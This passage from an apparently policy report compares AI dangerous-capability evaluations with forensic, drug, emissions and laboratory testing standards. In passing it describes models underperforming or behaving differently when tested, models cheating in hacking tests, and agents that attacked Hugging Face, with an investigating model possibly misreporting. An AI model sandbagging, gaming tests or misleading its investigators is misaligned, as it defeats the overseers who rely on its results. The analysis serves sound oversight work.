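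A withheld set of questions can also reveal a leak. Suppose evaluators randomly divide 400 questions into two halves and publish one. A new model scores 80% on the public half and 65% on the secret half. A gap of more than about 9 points would rarely occur by chance, so the model has probably learned from the published questions or very similar ones, in which case 65% is the better estimate of its ability.

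Leaked questions usually inflate a model's benchmark score. In a dangerous-capability test, a higher score makes the model look more dangerous, which at least errs towards caution. But a developer could also use leaked questions to train a model to refuse or fail them, making it look safer than it is. Keeping the questions secret protects against both problems, but only for a while, because each time an outside laboratory tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer's logs record the questions unless logging is turned off.

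When a test is secret, an opponent can't check it for bad questions, wrong answers or a faulty marking program. The joint exercises revealed faults of this kind in public tests. There is no reason to think that secret tests have fewer faults, and not as many people can notice them.

### Should weaker evidence support only weaker claims?

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call on NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to address this problem. They describe an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. A benchmark paper usually comes with code and data, but a claim that outside experts found a model gave no dangerous help with weapons may come with only a paragraph of prose. They propose tying the strength of a claim to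 what its authors share.

| Tier | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, data, marking rules and model version, sufficient for a rerun | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Private access for a confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, not a finding that a model is below a threshold |

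Authors would list each safety claim in their paper, with its scope and the material needed to check it. Reviewers could reject the authors' choice of tier. This would stop a developer from using secrecy to make a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A sceptical judge would treat an expert who refused to explain a test in roughly the same way.

The simplest objection is that the conference has little power over developers, who usually announce safety results in their own reports. A company that disliked the rule could choose not to submit a paper. The rule would burden academics more, because it covers any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the result. A university group with two researchers may struggle to arrange a confidential review.

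The proposal also treats access to a test as equivalent to reproducing its result. A panel that reads the code and prompts may spot a mistake, but the three institutes in 2024 had to run the tests themselves to discover that anything was wrong. For the controlled tier, a rerun by a second laboratory would be much stronger evidence than a reading. The restricted tier would rule out some claims for reasons unrelated to their truth. A careful weapons test that nobody outside government may see could be better than a public quiz, yet under the proposal it could not support a finding that the model is below a threshold.

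ISED suggests sharing sensitive results with vetted bodies, such as the members of the international network. Two or three of them could run the same secret test on the same stored copy of a model and publish only their scores and the spread between them. In American litigation, a court can also issue a protective order that lets the other side's expert examine confidential material without passing it on. Today judges have no second score from people who had no part in producing the first. Either route could provide one, although the public still couldn't check the test.

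## What do other regulated fields require of a test?

Crime laboratories, drug companies and carmakers also produce test results that a judge or regulator cannot easily check. Courts and regulators have spent decades working out what to demand of these tests, usually after a scandal. Most of their rules could apply to tests of AI models, though some would need changes.

### Forensic science: how often is the method wrong?

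Forensic examiners compare fingerprints, or the marks that guns leave on bullets, to decide whether two samples have the same source. For much of the twentieth century they told juries that they almost never made mistakes, although hardly anyone had measured how often they did. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (PCAST, 2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers, set out two standards for such methods. A method has "foundational validity" if studies have measured how repeatable, reproducible and accurate it is, and found it good enough on each for its intended use. It has "validity as applied" if the examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case at hand.

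For methods that depend on human judgement, the council accepts only "black-box" studies as proof of foundational validity. In these studies, researchers give many examiners pairs of samples whose true sources only the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. The samples must be as difficult as those in real cases. The researchers must fix the design and analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome and make their data available. Separate groups must also reach similar results.

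| Method and study | Wrong matches, best estimate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, another crime laboratory | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The council wants juries to hear the upper limit and examiners to leave inconclusive results out of the calculation. In its extreme example, a method gives 990 inconclusive results and ten wrong ones in 1,000 tests. It is wrong in 1% of all tests but in 100% of the conclusive ones. AI evaluators face the same choice with runs that crash. If 40 of 50 runs crash and the model succeeds in four of the other ten, its success rate is 8% of all runs or 40% of completed runs, and the second figure is much closer to what the model can do.

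A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of only one mistake in 11 million identifications. PCAST points out that this assumes the FBI had discovered every mistake. When the FBI used DNA to recheck 80 of its own microscopic hair matches, nine were wrong. A developer would repeat the fingerprint expert's error if it argued that its evaluations must be accurate because no model it had cleared had caused a disaster.

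AI evaluations also need a measured error rate, but evaluators cannot yet provide one for a whole verdict such as "this model cannot give expert-level help". They could provide one for the step where specialists rate a model's help from 0 to 4, a subjective method much like a fingerprint examiner's. Evaluators could show the specialists unlabelled advice from leading scientists, graduate students and AI models on a harmless problem, and count how often the ratings distinguish the scientists' advice from the students'. The emphasis would need to change, because the council worries most about false matches, which can convict innocent people, whereas a regulator of dangerous models would usually worry most about misses.

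### What did the critics say, and what did the courts do?

In a January 2021 statement, the US Department of Justice rejected the council's main claims. It argued that examiners observe patterns rather than measure them, so measurement science does not govern their work, and that American law lets experts rely on experience. It also denied that one fixed list of design criteria decides whether a method is valid, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates. According to a summary by Forensic Resources, a site for defence lawyers, the department also objected that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners or cases. The Innocence Project (2021), which works to free wrongly convicted people, called the statement inaccurate and asked the department to retract it.

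The argument about measurement would hardly help an AI developer, because a score of 62% is a measurement. The objection to a single error rate is stronger. The best estimates from the two fingerprint studies differ by a factor of 25, so an average of them would mislead a jury about either laboratory. One AI laboratory's miss rate may likewise be a poor guide to another's, but the sensible response is for each laboratory to measure its own.

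Courts have mostly continued to admit forensic evidence while restricting what experts may say about it. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) reviewed more than 300 American rulings on matching ammunition to guns, over half of them since 2009. It found that most judges who responded to scientific criticism of the method limited the wording of the testimony. One judge in Washington, D.C., allowed an examiner to say, at most, that the gun could not be excluded as the source. In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland accepted testimony that marks were consistent or inconsistent with a particular gun, but not an unqualified conclusion that the gun had fired the bullets.

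The National Institute of Justice, which keeps a database of decisions on the council's work, notes that researchers have published properly designed black-box studies of firearms since 2016. These studies have helped the prosecution by persuading many courts to admit the evidence, though courts still limit its wording.

The courts remain divided, however. In *State v. Adams* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Oregon held that the state had not shown the usual method of matching ammunition to be scientifically valid. Each examiner decides whether two marks agree well enough by comparing them with the closest false match he or she remembers. The court accepted that many examiners do better than chance, but held that nobody can replicate the method, because even examiners who reach the same answer have each applied their own unstated standard. The state's Supreme Court has agreed to review *Adams*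 (Court of Appeals of Oregon, 2025). Ten weeks after *Adams*, the Superior Court of New Jersey admitted the same kind of evidence in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). It considered itself bound by precedent, but also examined how the examiners had applied the method in that case.

The reasoning in *Adams* points to a possible weakness in expert red-teaming. If two biologists both rate a model's help as a 3, their agreement is weak evidence unless they worked from the same written description of what a 3 requires. Limits on how experts word their testimony could also apply to red-teaming. A judge might let a witness say that a model's answers were "consistent with expert-level assistance" but not that the model provides it. Jurors may not notice the difference, and *Judging Firearms Evidence* expresses doubt that such limits adequately inform them about a method's weaknesses.

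### Breath tests: did anyone skip a step?

Police in New Jersey measure drivers' alcohol levels with the Alcotest, a machine made by Draeger. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court decided whether its results were reliable enough to convict people. Software experts examined the machine's source code for the case and found an error that could produce a wrong result when the police took a third breath sample. The court admitted the machine's results in general, but required a correction for that error and recalibration every six months.

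Other courts have been less willing to give defendants access to software. In a 2022 decision listed in the National Institute of Justice's database, New York's highest court upheld a refusal to give a defendant the source code of a DNA-matching program.

The case for inspecting code applies fully to the software that runs and marks an AI evaluation, where a small bug can change every score. It applies much less to the model itself, because experts can follow how a breath machine's program calculates a result, but nobody can do that with a model's billions of weights.

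Ten years later, the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) concerned a missing thermometer reading in the calibration of the same machine. To calibrate an Alcotest, a police coordinator heats solutions with known amounts of alcohol to 34°C, about the temperature of human breath, and the machine analyses the vapour. The coordinator must first check the temperature with a separate thermometer whose accuracy is traceable to the national standard. If the reading is more than 0.2 degrees out, the calibration stops. Prosecutors alleged that one coordinator had skipped this check on three machines and falsely certified that he had done it.

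That cast doubt on the breath samples that 20,667 people had given on machines he calibrated over several years. More than 13,000 of their cases had ended in findings of guilt, according to an order by the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019).

The state argued that the thermometer was unnecessary because two other probes also measured the temperature. But Draeger had made and calibrated both probes. If its laboratory had used the wrong temperature, all its equipment could have shown the same wrong value. The chemist who designed the procedure testified that he had included an independent thermometer for this reason. The argument was also hard to reconcile with the state's own rule that a bad thermometer reading must stop the calibration.

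An expert testified that an undetected error of one degree would change a reading by 7%. In the court's example, a driver with an alcohol level of 0.075% could get a reading of 0.082%. (A 7% error would give about 0.080%, which also reaches the legal limit of 0.08%.) The court excluded all results from machines calibrated without the thermometer. It did not need to find that any particular driver's result was wrong, because the state had to show that the results were reliable, and without the thermometer nobody could say how uncertain they were.

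The rule applies to AI with little change. A protocol might require evaluators to confirm before each run that the model's tools work, or to try the test on a model known to have the capability. A developer that can't show it made the required checks may be unable to use the result of an otherwise sound test. It can't rely on its other checks if they share a source of error, as they would if the developer had supplied the model, the test software and the AI grader. An outside laboratory's own software would serve the same purpose as the independent thermometer.

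If an opponent can later point out any promised check that is missing, a developer has a reason to promise fewer checks, so a regulator would have to set a minimum.

### Drug trials: who chose the measure, and when?

Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a new drug works. Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, such a study needs a clear objective, a valid comparison with a control group, a way of assigning patients that minimises bias, and reliable measures of the result. It must also limit bias among patients, observers and data analysts, which is commonly done by hiding who received the drug.

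Companies must also specify their criteria for analysis beforehand. PCAST cites the FDA's view that changing them after seeing the results compromises a trial's validity. It also notes that the company usually pays for a trial while independent doctors conduct it.

A fixed plan prevents a company from picking the most favourable of several results. For AI, the arithmetic shows which part of the plan matters most. Consider a developer that tries three prompts on a model with a dangerous capability, where each prompt has an independent 20% chance of missing it:

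| Rule for reporting | Chance of missing the capability |
|---|---|
| Use one prompt chosen beforehand | 20% |
| Report the lowest of the three results | 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% |
| Report the highest of the three results | 0.2³ ≈ 0.8% |

So evaluators should not copy the drug rule exactly. A drug company that keeps trying new analyses until one succeeds is misleading its regulator, but an evaluator who keeps trying new prompts is doing good elicitation. What evaluators need to fix in advance is the threshold, the measure and a commitment to report the highest valid score. They can then leave the choice of prompts open. (More attempts also bring more lucky successes, so they should repeat the best set-up on fresh tasks.)

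The drug rules need few changes to work for trials of how much a model helps people. The 2025 laboratory trial of beginners in biology already followed most of those rules.

The larger difference is whether the law requires approval before release. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a weak trial delays the product. Under California's SB 53, a developer can release a model after a weak evaluation if it has kept the promises in its framework.

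### Chemical safety: could someone reconstruct the study?

In the mid-1970s, FDA inspectors found serious faults in animal tests of drugs and chemicals, including tests at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then one of the largest American testing companies. Its staff had invented data and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording the swap. In their notes, they marked animals that nobody had examined in time as "TBD", for "too badly decomposed". Regulators had relied on the company's reports to approve many products. In 1983, a jury convicted three of its former managers of fraud.

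The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) regulations, which took effect in 1979. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted similar principles in 1981. Under GLP, each study has a written protocol and one director responsible for it. Staff record data as they collect it, and anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. The laboratory keeps the raw data in an archive so an inspector can reconstruct the study from the original observations instead of trusting the final report.

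GLP also requires a quality assurance unit to inspect the study while it is under way. The unit's members take no part in conducting the study and report to the laboratory's management. They are not independent of the company, but this arrangement makes it harder for one team to hide a problem from everyone else.

These rules suit AI evaluations well. The raw data would be the transcripts, settings and grades, which computers can store automatically and cheaply. An evaluation's records can even be better than those of an animal study, because anyone with a stored copy of the model can run the evaluation again, while a dissected rat can't be retested.

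But GLP mostly governs how a laboratory conducts and records a study, not whether the study is worth conducting, so a developer could keep perfect records of a test that was far too easy.

### Vehicle emissions: does the product behave the same outside the test?

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They drove three diesel cars on public roads and measured the exhaust with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit in a laboratory, where they ran on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel car could meet it there.

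Volkswagen put software in about 11 million cars worldwide that switched on the full emission controls only during laboratory tests. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. For more than a year, Volkswagen attributed the higher emissions on the road to technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

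American and EU law already banned "defeat devices" of this kind. Both define a defeat device mainly by its effect, as a part or program that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect to meet, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. So a regulator can show that a car has one without proving why the company installed it.

The ban had not been enough because the official tests were predictable. After the scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might test cars under additional conditions. The EU had been preparing road tests for several years and made them compulsory for new types of car from September 2017.

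AI law has no direct equivalent of a ban on defeat devices. If a developer rigged a test, California could punish it for publishing a misleading result, and the EU Code requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. A legislature could go further and prohibit any feature that lowers a model's performance during a test unless the developer discloses it to the evaluators. The ban would need an exception for safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, much as emissions law has an exception for features that protect the engine.

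Such a ban would work best against features a developer built deliberately, like the software Volkswagen's engineers wrote to recognise the test. An AI developer may not know that its model has learned to underperform, and existing methods can't reliably detect this. Punishing developers anyway would encourage them to look harder, but would also penalise some for something they had no good way to find.

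The road test is harder to copy for AI models. The researchers needed only cars, not Volkswagen's permission, and outsiders can similarly buy access to a public AI model and compare its programming skills with the published scores. But the public product will usually refuse to answer questions about weapons, so outsiders learn about its safeguards rather than its ability. To measure the ability, they need the developer's cooperation.

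### Laboratories: who checks the checker?

Many testing laboratories, including those run by water companies and crime laboratories, work under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory and, if satisfied, accredits it for particular tests. The laboratory must be impartial, employ competent staff, use suitable methods, keep technical records and evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements.

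Accreditation can expose misconduct without preventing it. *Judging Firearms Evidence* describes how Washington, D.C.'s crime laboratory reported that one gun had fired the cartridges from two killings. The mistake came to light only because prosecutors hired independent examiners, who concluded that there were two guns. The laboratory's own staff agreed when they looked again, but after a meeting with managers they reported the result as "inconclusive". The accreditation body audited the laboratory, found that managers had acted to conceal the errors, and suspended the laboratory's accreditation.

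PCAST adds that accreditation can't substitute for evidence that a method works. A well-run laboratory could be accredited for an AI test that measures the wrong thing.

Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories and compares their answers. The usual score is:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) ÷ standard deviation

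If the accepted value is 60, the standard deviation is 5 and a laboratory reports 71, its z-score is 2.2. A score beyond 2 in either direction is normally a warning, and one beyond 3 requires the laboratory to investigate.

AI has one advantage here, because copies of a stored model are identical, whereas bottles of river water always differ slightly. But the accepted value often comes from the participants' own results, which are a poor guide when most participants have elicited too little of the model's ability. The laboratory that reported 71 might be the only one to have found its full extent, so the organiser should have the other laboratories try that laboratory's set-up before marking it down.

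The standard also covers results close to a legal limit. A laboratory that declares a pass or a fail needs a decision rule that states how it accounts for uncertainty. Many decision rules use a guard band, a range next to the limit in which a result does not count as a pass.

Take a legal limit of 10 micrograms of a contaminant per litre of water, and a laboratory whose measurements have a standard uncertainty of 0.5. It reports 9.6. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the water, there is a 21% chance that the true level is above 10. A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty:

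acceptance limit = legal limit − guard band = 10 − (2 × 0.5) = 9

At a result of exactly 9, the chance that the water exceeds the legal limit is only about 2%. The verdict on 9.6 depends on the rule:

| Decision rule | Highest result that passes | Verdict on 9.6 | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the uncertainty | 10 | Pass | Shared |
| Require proof that the water is safe | 9 | Fail | The water company |
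| Require proof that the water is unsafe | 11 | Pass | People who drink the water |

Under the last rule, a result of 10.9 would also pass, although the water would have a 96% chance of being over the limit. The EU's road tests for cars began with a rule of this type, allowing 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because portable equipment is less precise.

Guard bands apply directly to AI, and a framework that sets a limit of "below 60%" is incomplete without one. But a guard band covers only the measured spread of results, so a developer still needs a separate margin for poor elicitation.

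### Where is the comparison weak?

AI evaluators have no proper reference material. Technicians calibrate a breathalyzer using a solution of known alcohol content. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model in which researchers have hidden an ability, but nobody has a model whose ability to help build a weapon is known.

Patients and AI models, unlike river water, may also react to being tested. Drug researchers give the control group a placebo so that patients don't know which treatment they are on. Evaluators can similarly try to make a test look like ordinary work, though newer models are better at recognising tests.

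Finally, AI tests go out of date quickly. New Jersey courts were still relying in 2018 on a calibration procedure for breath machines written in 2004, whereas an AI test can become too easy within months. Bisconti and Galisai observe that standards normally depend on stable methods that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results. They suggest that developers define in advance which changes to a model require a new evaluation, which would serve roughly the same purpose as recalibrating breath machines every six months.

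Rules about how to run a test therefore carry over better than rules that prescribe particular tests. A regulator can require a fixed threshold, a control group, raw data and a decision rule for any evaluation, including one that does not exist yet.

| Requirement | Purpose | AI equivalent | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate from blind studies | Show how often the method is wrong | Whole evaluations of models with known abilities | A few small exercises; no reliable rate |
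| Proof that staff followed the procedure | Show that a sound method was properly used | A signed record of every check | Left mostly to each developer |
| Inspection of test software | Find faults that affect every result | Access to the scaffold and marking program | Open for many public tests, closed for the most sensitive |
| Plan fixed in advance | Stop the tester choosing a convenient result | Fixed threshold and measure; highest valid score reported | Common in research trials, uneven in company tests |
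| Control group | Separate the product's effect from everything else | People doing the same task without the model | Used in studies of uplift and persuasion |
| Archived raw data and a quality unit | Let others reconstruct the study | Stored transcripts and models; checks by uninvolved staff | No common standard |
| Ban on defeat devices, with road tests | Catch products that behave differently when tested | Disclosure of anything that lowers scores; comparison with real use | No specific ban; some comparisons by developers |
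| Accreditation and proficiency tests | Show that a laboratory is competent | Several laboratories testing one stored model | Joint government exercises, but no public comparison on a dangerous capability |
| Decision rule with a guard band | Settle in advance how to treat a close result | An acceptance limit set below the threshold | Few developers publish a numerical margin |

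## Who should run the tests, and what record must they keep?

Developers run most dangerous-capability tests on their own models, and they usually choose the outsiders who run the rest. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists points out that parents would not trust toys that only the toymaker had certified as safe. Government institutes also test models, so the Federation slightly overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies and the vendors they select. But in Britain and the United States, those institutes need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, unless its weights are already public.

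| Tester | Access | Independence | Skill | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | None; it benefits from a clean result | Knows the model best | Nothing has to leave the company |
| Outside evaluator paid by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | May want the next contract | Often specialises in one danger | Adds another site to protect |
| Government institute | Voluntary in Britain and the US; the European Commission can demand it | No commercial stake, but possible political pressure | Can use secret information about weapons and attackers | Vetted staff, but test sites can still fail |
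| Accredited auditor | Depends on the law behind the audit | Bound by rules, though the developer may still pay | Knows how to audit; may not know AI | Can work on the developer's premises |

The developer is usually best at elicitation, because its engineers can retrain the model with the best methods available, but it is a poor choice for deciding what a score means. It would be sensible for the developer to prepare the strongest version of the model, and for an outside team to set the rule-out score, run the test on questions the developer has not seen, and write the report.

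Payment can compromise even a capable outsider. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol's reports to them were deliberately misleading. OpenAI was therefore the subject of an investigation that it also funded and supplied with its main tool. The findings may still be right, but a court would have good reason to trust those that went against OpenAI more than those in its favour.

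The Federation proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from participating companies, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing a client. But participation would be voluntary, so companies with the most to hide could stay out.

### What do the rules require now?

The EU *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code does not specify when a fee creates financial dependence. An evaluator that earned 2% of its income from the developer would probably count as independent, but one that earned 80% probably would not.

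A developer needs no outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when it looks for one early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The benchmark comparison means little if the benchmarks are saturated, and the developer itself judges whether any other difference would materially raise the risk.

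Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents.

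The audit checks compliance with the Act and doesn't retest the model, so a developer could pass it with a threshold that was far too high. The audit is still useful because an auditor might notice that the promised test never took place, that staff lowered the number of attempts, or that nobody had the authority to stop a release. Sound plans commonly fail in these ways.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no recognised method exists for auditing a frontier AI developer. Accountants share detailed rules for checking a company's books, while auditors have no equivalent for checking whether a biology evaluation followed a framework. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI researchers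 may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The first few audits may therefore set the standard for later ones, even if they are poor.

California has twice decided against mandatory audits. Lawfare recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them, in 2024, and that legislators later removed the requirement from SB 53. In August 2026, the legislature passed another bill, SB 813, under which a state agency would certify independent organisations to verify AI models by January 2028. Certification would help a court judge whether an evaluator is competent, but it would not by itself give the evaluator access to a model to test.

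Britain has the opposite problem, because its skilled tester, AISI, has no legal powers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that AISI depends on developers' goodwill and that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. In September, the US was reported to have asked to test new models before Britain does, which could leave AISI less time before each release. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory access and of independent verification among ten gaps in British AI safety law in its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

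In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI sets out to work with companies on technical practices that could later inform formal standards. It is not asking for powers to impose requirements. AISI is particularly concerned with risks that now appear while a company is still developing a model. A test just before release comes too late for those risks, so evaluators would also need access to unfinished versions.

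American government testing is mostly voluntary too. The Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, CAISI, tests models alongside the classified process that CEPA mentions in *Britain sets AI safety standards*. When CAISI agreed to new voluntary evaluations in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards CAISI would use.

### Which claims can each level of access support?

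An independent tester with poor access may produce weaker evidence than the developer does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box testers can only send inputs and read outputs, though the version they use may have its filters turned off. Grey-box testers also get limited access to the model's internals or can fine-tune it on their own data. White-box testers can examine and change all its internal activity.

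| Access | What it adds | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Normal use, with all safeguards | Ordinary users can, or usually can't, get this help |
| Helpful-only version, filters off | Removes most refusals | Refusals do not explain a low score |
| Fine-tuning and output probabilities | Brings out hidden or rare behaviour | The model probably lacks the ability |
| Full internal access | Looks for abilities that outputs don't reveal | The strongest available claim that the model lacks the ability |
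| The developer's own results and transcripts | Shows how the company tested | The company reported its tests fairly |

Proving that a model has an ability requires much less access, because one genuine success through the public product is enough. To show that the model lacks the ability, testers need at least the level of access in the third row, because fine-tuning was much better than prompting at recovering hidden abilities.

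Access to output probabilities can also save an enormous number of attempts. To show by repeated sampling that a model gives a particular short answer less than once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators need 2,995 failures. If they can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible word, they can calculate the rate directly. (This works only for a short answer to a fixed question, and only if the model does not reason at length first.)

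Developers can give evaluators white-box access without handing over the weights. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises or use an interface that lets them run these tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Information about the developer's own tests varies just as much. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is more useful than no information, but an expert could not use it to check any score. Full transcripts would let the expert see whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool had crashed.

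Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. They match the lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, to what the Code calls best practice. They match grey-box access with substantial information to the state of the art. This is their interpretation rather than the Commission's, but the Code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art, so a developer that offers only black-box access for a major new model would be taking a legal risk.

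Testers also need time to use their access. AISI and Apollo Research had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the Code's 20 business days. For GPT-5, the longest continuous access was between two and three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), though the access included a version without refusal training or filters. With so little time, testers tend to reuse existing tests and find obvious problems, and they can make little use of extensive internal data. But if testing takes four weeks, the developer may change the model so much in that time that customers get a different version from the one tested.

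### What should the evidence file contain?

A court may examine the test years later, when none of the original testers are available. The file below would let another expert reconstruct what they did, and each item addresses a challenge that an opposing lawyer could raise.

| Item in the file | Challenge it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with a fingerprint of its weights | "You tested a different model" |
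| Instructions, filters, tools, token limit and other settings | "A safeguard or a small budget produced the low score" |
| Plan, measure and rule-out score, fixed and dated before testing | "You moved the line after seeing the result" |
| Tasks, marking rules and code | "The test was faulty" |
| Every attempt, including crashed and abandoned runs | "You left out the results you disliked" |
| How the baseline group was recruited and what it could use | "You chose an unfair comparison" |
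| Instructions to graders and how often graders agreed | "Another grader would have marked it differently" |
| Testers' qualifications, employers and payments | "They were not competent or not independent" |
| Every departure from the plan, with the reason | "The laboratory ignored its own procedure" |
| Limits of the test and any disagreement about the result | "The conclusion claims more than the test showed" |

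A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can work out the weights from the string, so a developer can publish the fingerprint without revealing the model. If the case comes to court five years later, an expert can recalculate the fingerprint from the stored copy and check that it matches the published one. American federal courts accept a qualified person's certificate of such a match as proof that an electronic copy is genuine.

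The fingerprint is weaker evidence when evaluators reach the model through an interface, because the developer could supply the fingerprint of one version and run another. That risk would be lower if an outside witness watched the model being loaded. The file must also include the settings, because two tests of identical weights can give different results if the instructions or filters have changed.

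Evaluators can use the same method to prove when they fixed a secret plan. They add a long random string to the document, publish its fingerprint before testing, and reveal the document later if a court asks for it. Without the string, someone who knew the rest of the text could try every rule-out score from 1% to 100% and see which one produced the published fingerprint.

The record should include crashed runs, even if the evaluators rightly exclude them from the score. The opposing expert needs the logs to check that these runs failed because of software faults and weren't excluded because the model did too well. Evaluators should also keep complete transcripts, which can show whether the model cheated to get the answer, because a final score does not. AISI has found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability.

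On qualifications, the Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and respected evaluation method, or three years' work in the field.

### How complete are published reports?

Most readers see only the developer's public report, which contains a small part of this file. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such reports on chemical and biological question sets, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist covers much of the table above, as well as what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

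McCaslin and colleagues found that reports often omit basic details of method. They also describe how OpenAI tested o3 on a published set of laboratory questions but changed them from multiple choice to open questions, which a careless reader could miss. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but the scores were no longer comparable with those on the original.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and looks for changes that would noticeably help readers. The reports predate STREAM, so they are a baseline and not evidence that companies have ignored it. Kaur's later review of nine disclosures suggests that reporting still needed much improvement.

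A related proposal, *EvalCards* (2025), would have developers report the metric and prompting set-up for each score, and whether the test used text, images or both. The last detail matters for the virology test because some of its scores cover only the questions without images.

STREAM measures the quality of the report, not the test, but a clear report makes it much harder to hide that a test was too easy.

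The Code gives the EU's AI Office more than the public gets. Each developer's report to the Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any others that materially affect the assessment. Five is enough to see what a test looks like, but too few to check its quality. If 10% of transcripts contain a serious fault, the chance that five random samples include one is:

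1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for more, so developers have to keep the full set.

### How long must the record, and the model, survive?

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Detailed description of evaluations, results and safeguards | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| EU Code | Information about serious incidents | At least five years |
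| California SB 53 | Information removed from published documents | Five years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit report | While the model is in use, plus five years |

The Code's ten-year retention period matches the normal outer limit on the Commission's power to impose a fine. California's five-year period may be too short if harm appears late. If someone is injured six years after a release, the developer may already have lawfully deleted the details it withheld.

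None of these periods applies to the model itself, so a developer could keep every document for ten years and delete the weights after one. An expert could then check the arithmetic and the marking but could not try a better prompt, which is often the main point in dispute. Charnock and colleagues also consider continued access to superseded models important for independent replication.

Storing a model is cheap. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Protecting the copy from theft and keeping hardware and software that can still run it are expensive. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so a large developer can evidently bear the burden. That promise does not guarantee outsiders access, and it may not cover the helpful-only version that evaluators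 tested.

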